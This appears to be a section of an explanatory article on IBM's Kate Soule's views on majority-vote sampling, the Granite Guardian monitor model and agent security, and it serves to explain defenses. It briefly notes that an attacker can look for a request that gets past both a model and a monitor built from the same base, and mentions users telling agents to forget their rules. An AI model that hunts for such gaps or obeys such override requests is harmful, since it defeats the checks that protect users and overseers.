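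A simple version is to ask the same question five times and take the most common answer. If a model is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and its mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. The method makes results worse for a model that is usually wrong. At 40% accuracy, the majority is right only 32% of the time. The gain is also usually smaller than in this calculation because real mistakes are not independent. A model that misunderstands a question once is likely to misunderstand it again.

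Running an eight-billion-parameter model five times also takes five times as much computing, about the same as running a 40-billion-parameter model once. But the small model fits on a cheaper machine, and the software can save the extra runs for questions where they help. Generative computing is therefore a way to choose a point on Soule's cost curve after the model is finished.

The idea is IBM's as well as Soule's. Her colleague Sriram Raghavan made a similar case for small models and generative computing in the Eye on A.I. episode *#335 Sriram Raghavan*.

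### Guardrails, agents and private data

Soule's remarks on safety are mostly about practical security. Her main principle is that a system needs several layers of defense, because the safeguards trained into a language model can fail. IBM's extra layer is Granite Guardian, a version of Granite that the company trained further to monitor other models. It checks users' prompts for harmful requests and attempts to get around the rules, and checks the model's responses for harmful, biased or invented content. It can work alongside any language model, including one from OpenAI.

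Guardian can also check an agent's requests to other software. Soule's example was an agent that looks her up in a personnel database. If it wrongly fills in Cambridge, England, instead of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the database will return the wrong record and the agent will carry on as if it were correct. Guardian compares the request with the earlier conversation to catch made-up details like this before they do damage.

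Two layers of protection are most useful when they fail in different ways. Guardian is built from Granite, so it may share some weaknesses with the Granite model it checks, and an attacker can look for a request that gets past both. A company with sensitive uses might do better to combine checkers from different developers.

She was also concerned about the data that agents retrieve. An agent might have access to every employee's records while its user may see only their own. Soule said IBM was designing its models together with BeeAI, its software for building agents, so that a model could recognize which information to hide and which instructions no later message could override. This would help if a user told the agent to forget its rules. A stronger protection for personnel records is to give the agent only the user's access rights, so that the model never receives records the user may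 not see. Training the model is a sensible second safeguard for cases where the agent needs to see more than the user.

Soule has made no known public statement about catastrophic or long-term risks from AI. She was on the *Mixture of Experts* panels that discussed the company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and the race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks, that November, but her comments in those discussions are not available in writing. In October 2025 she told RedMonk that closed labs pursuing general intelligence were doing "really amazing and exciting things", before arguing for open development. The remark praised their technology but did not address its dangers.
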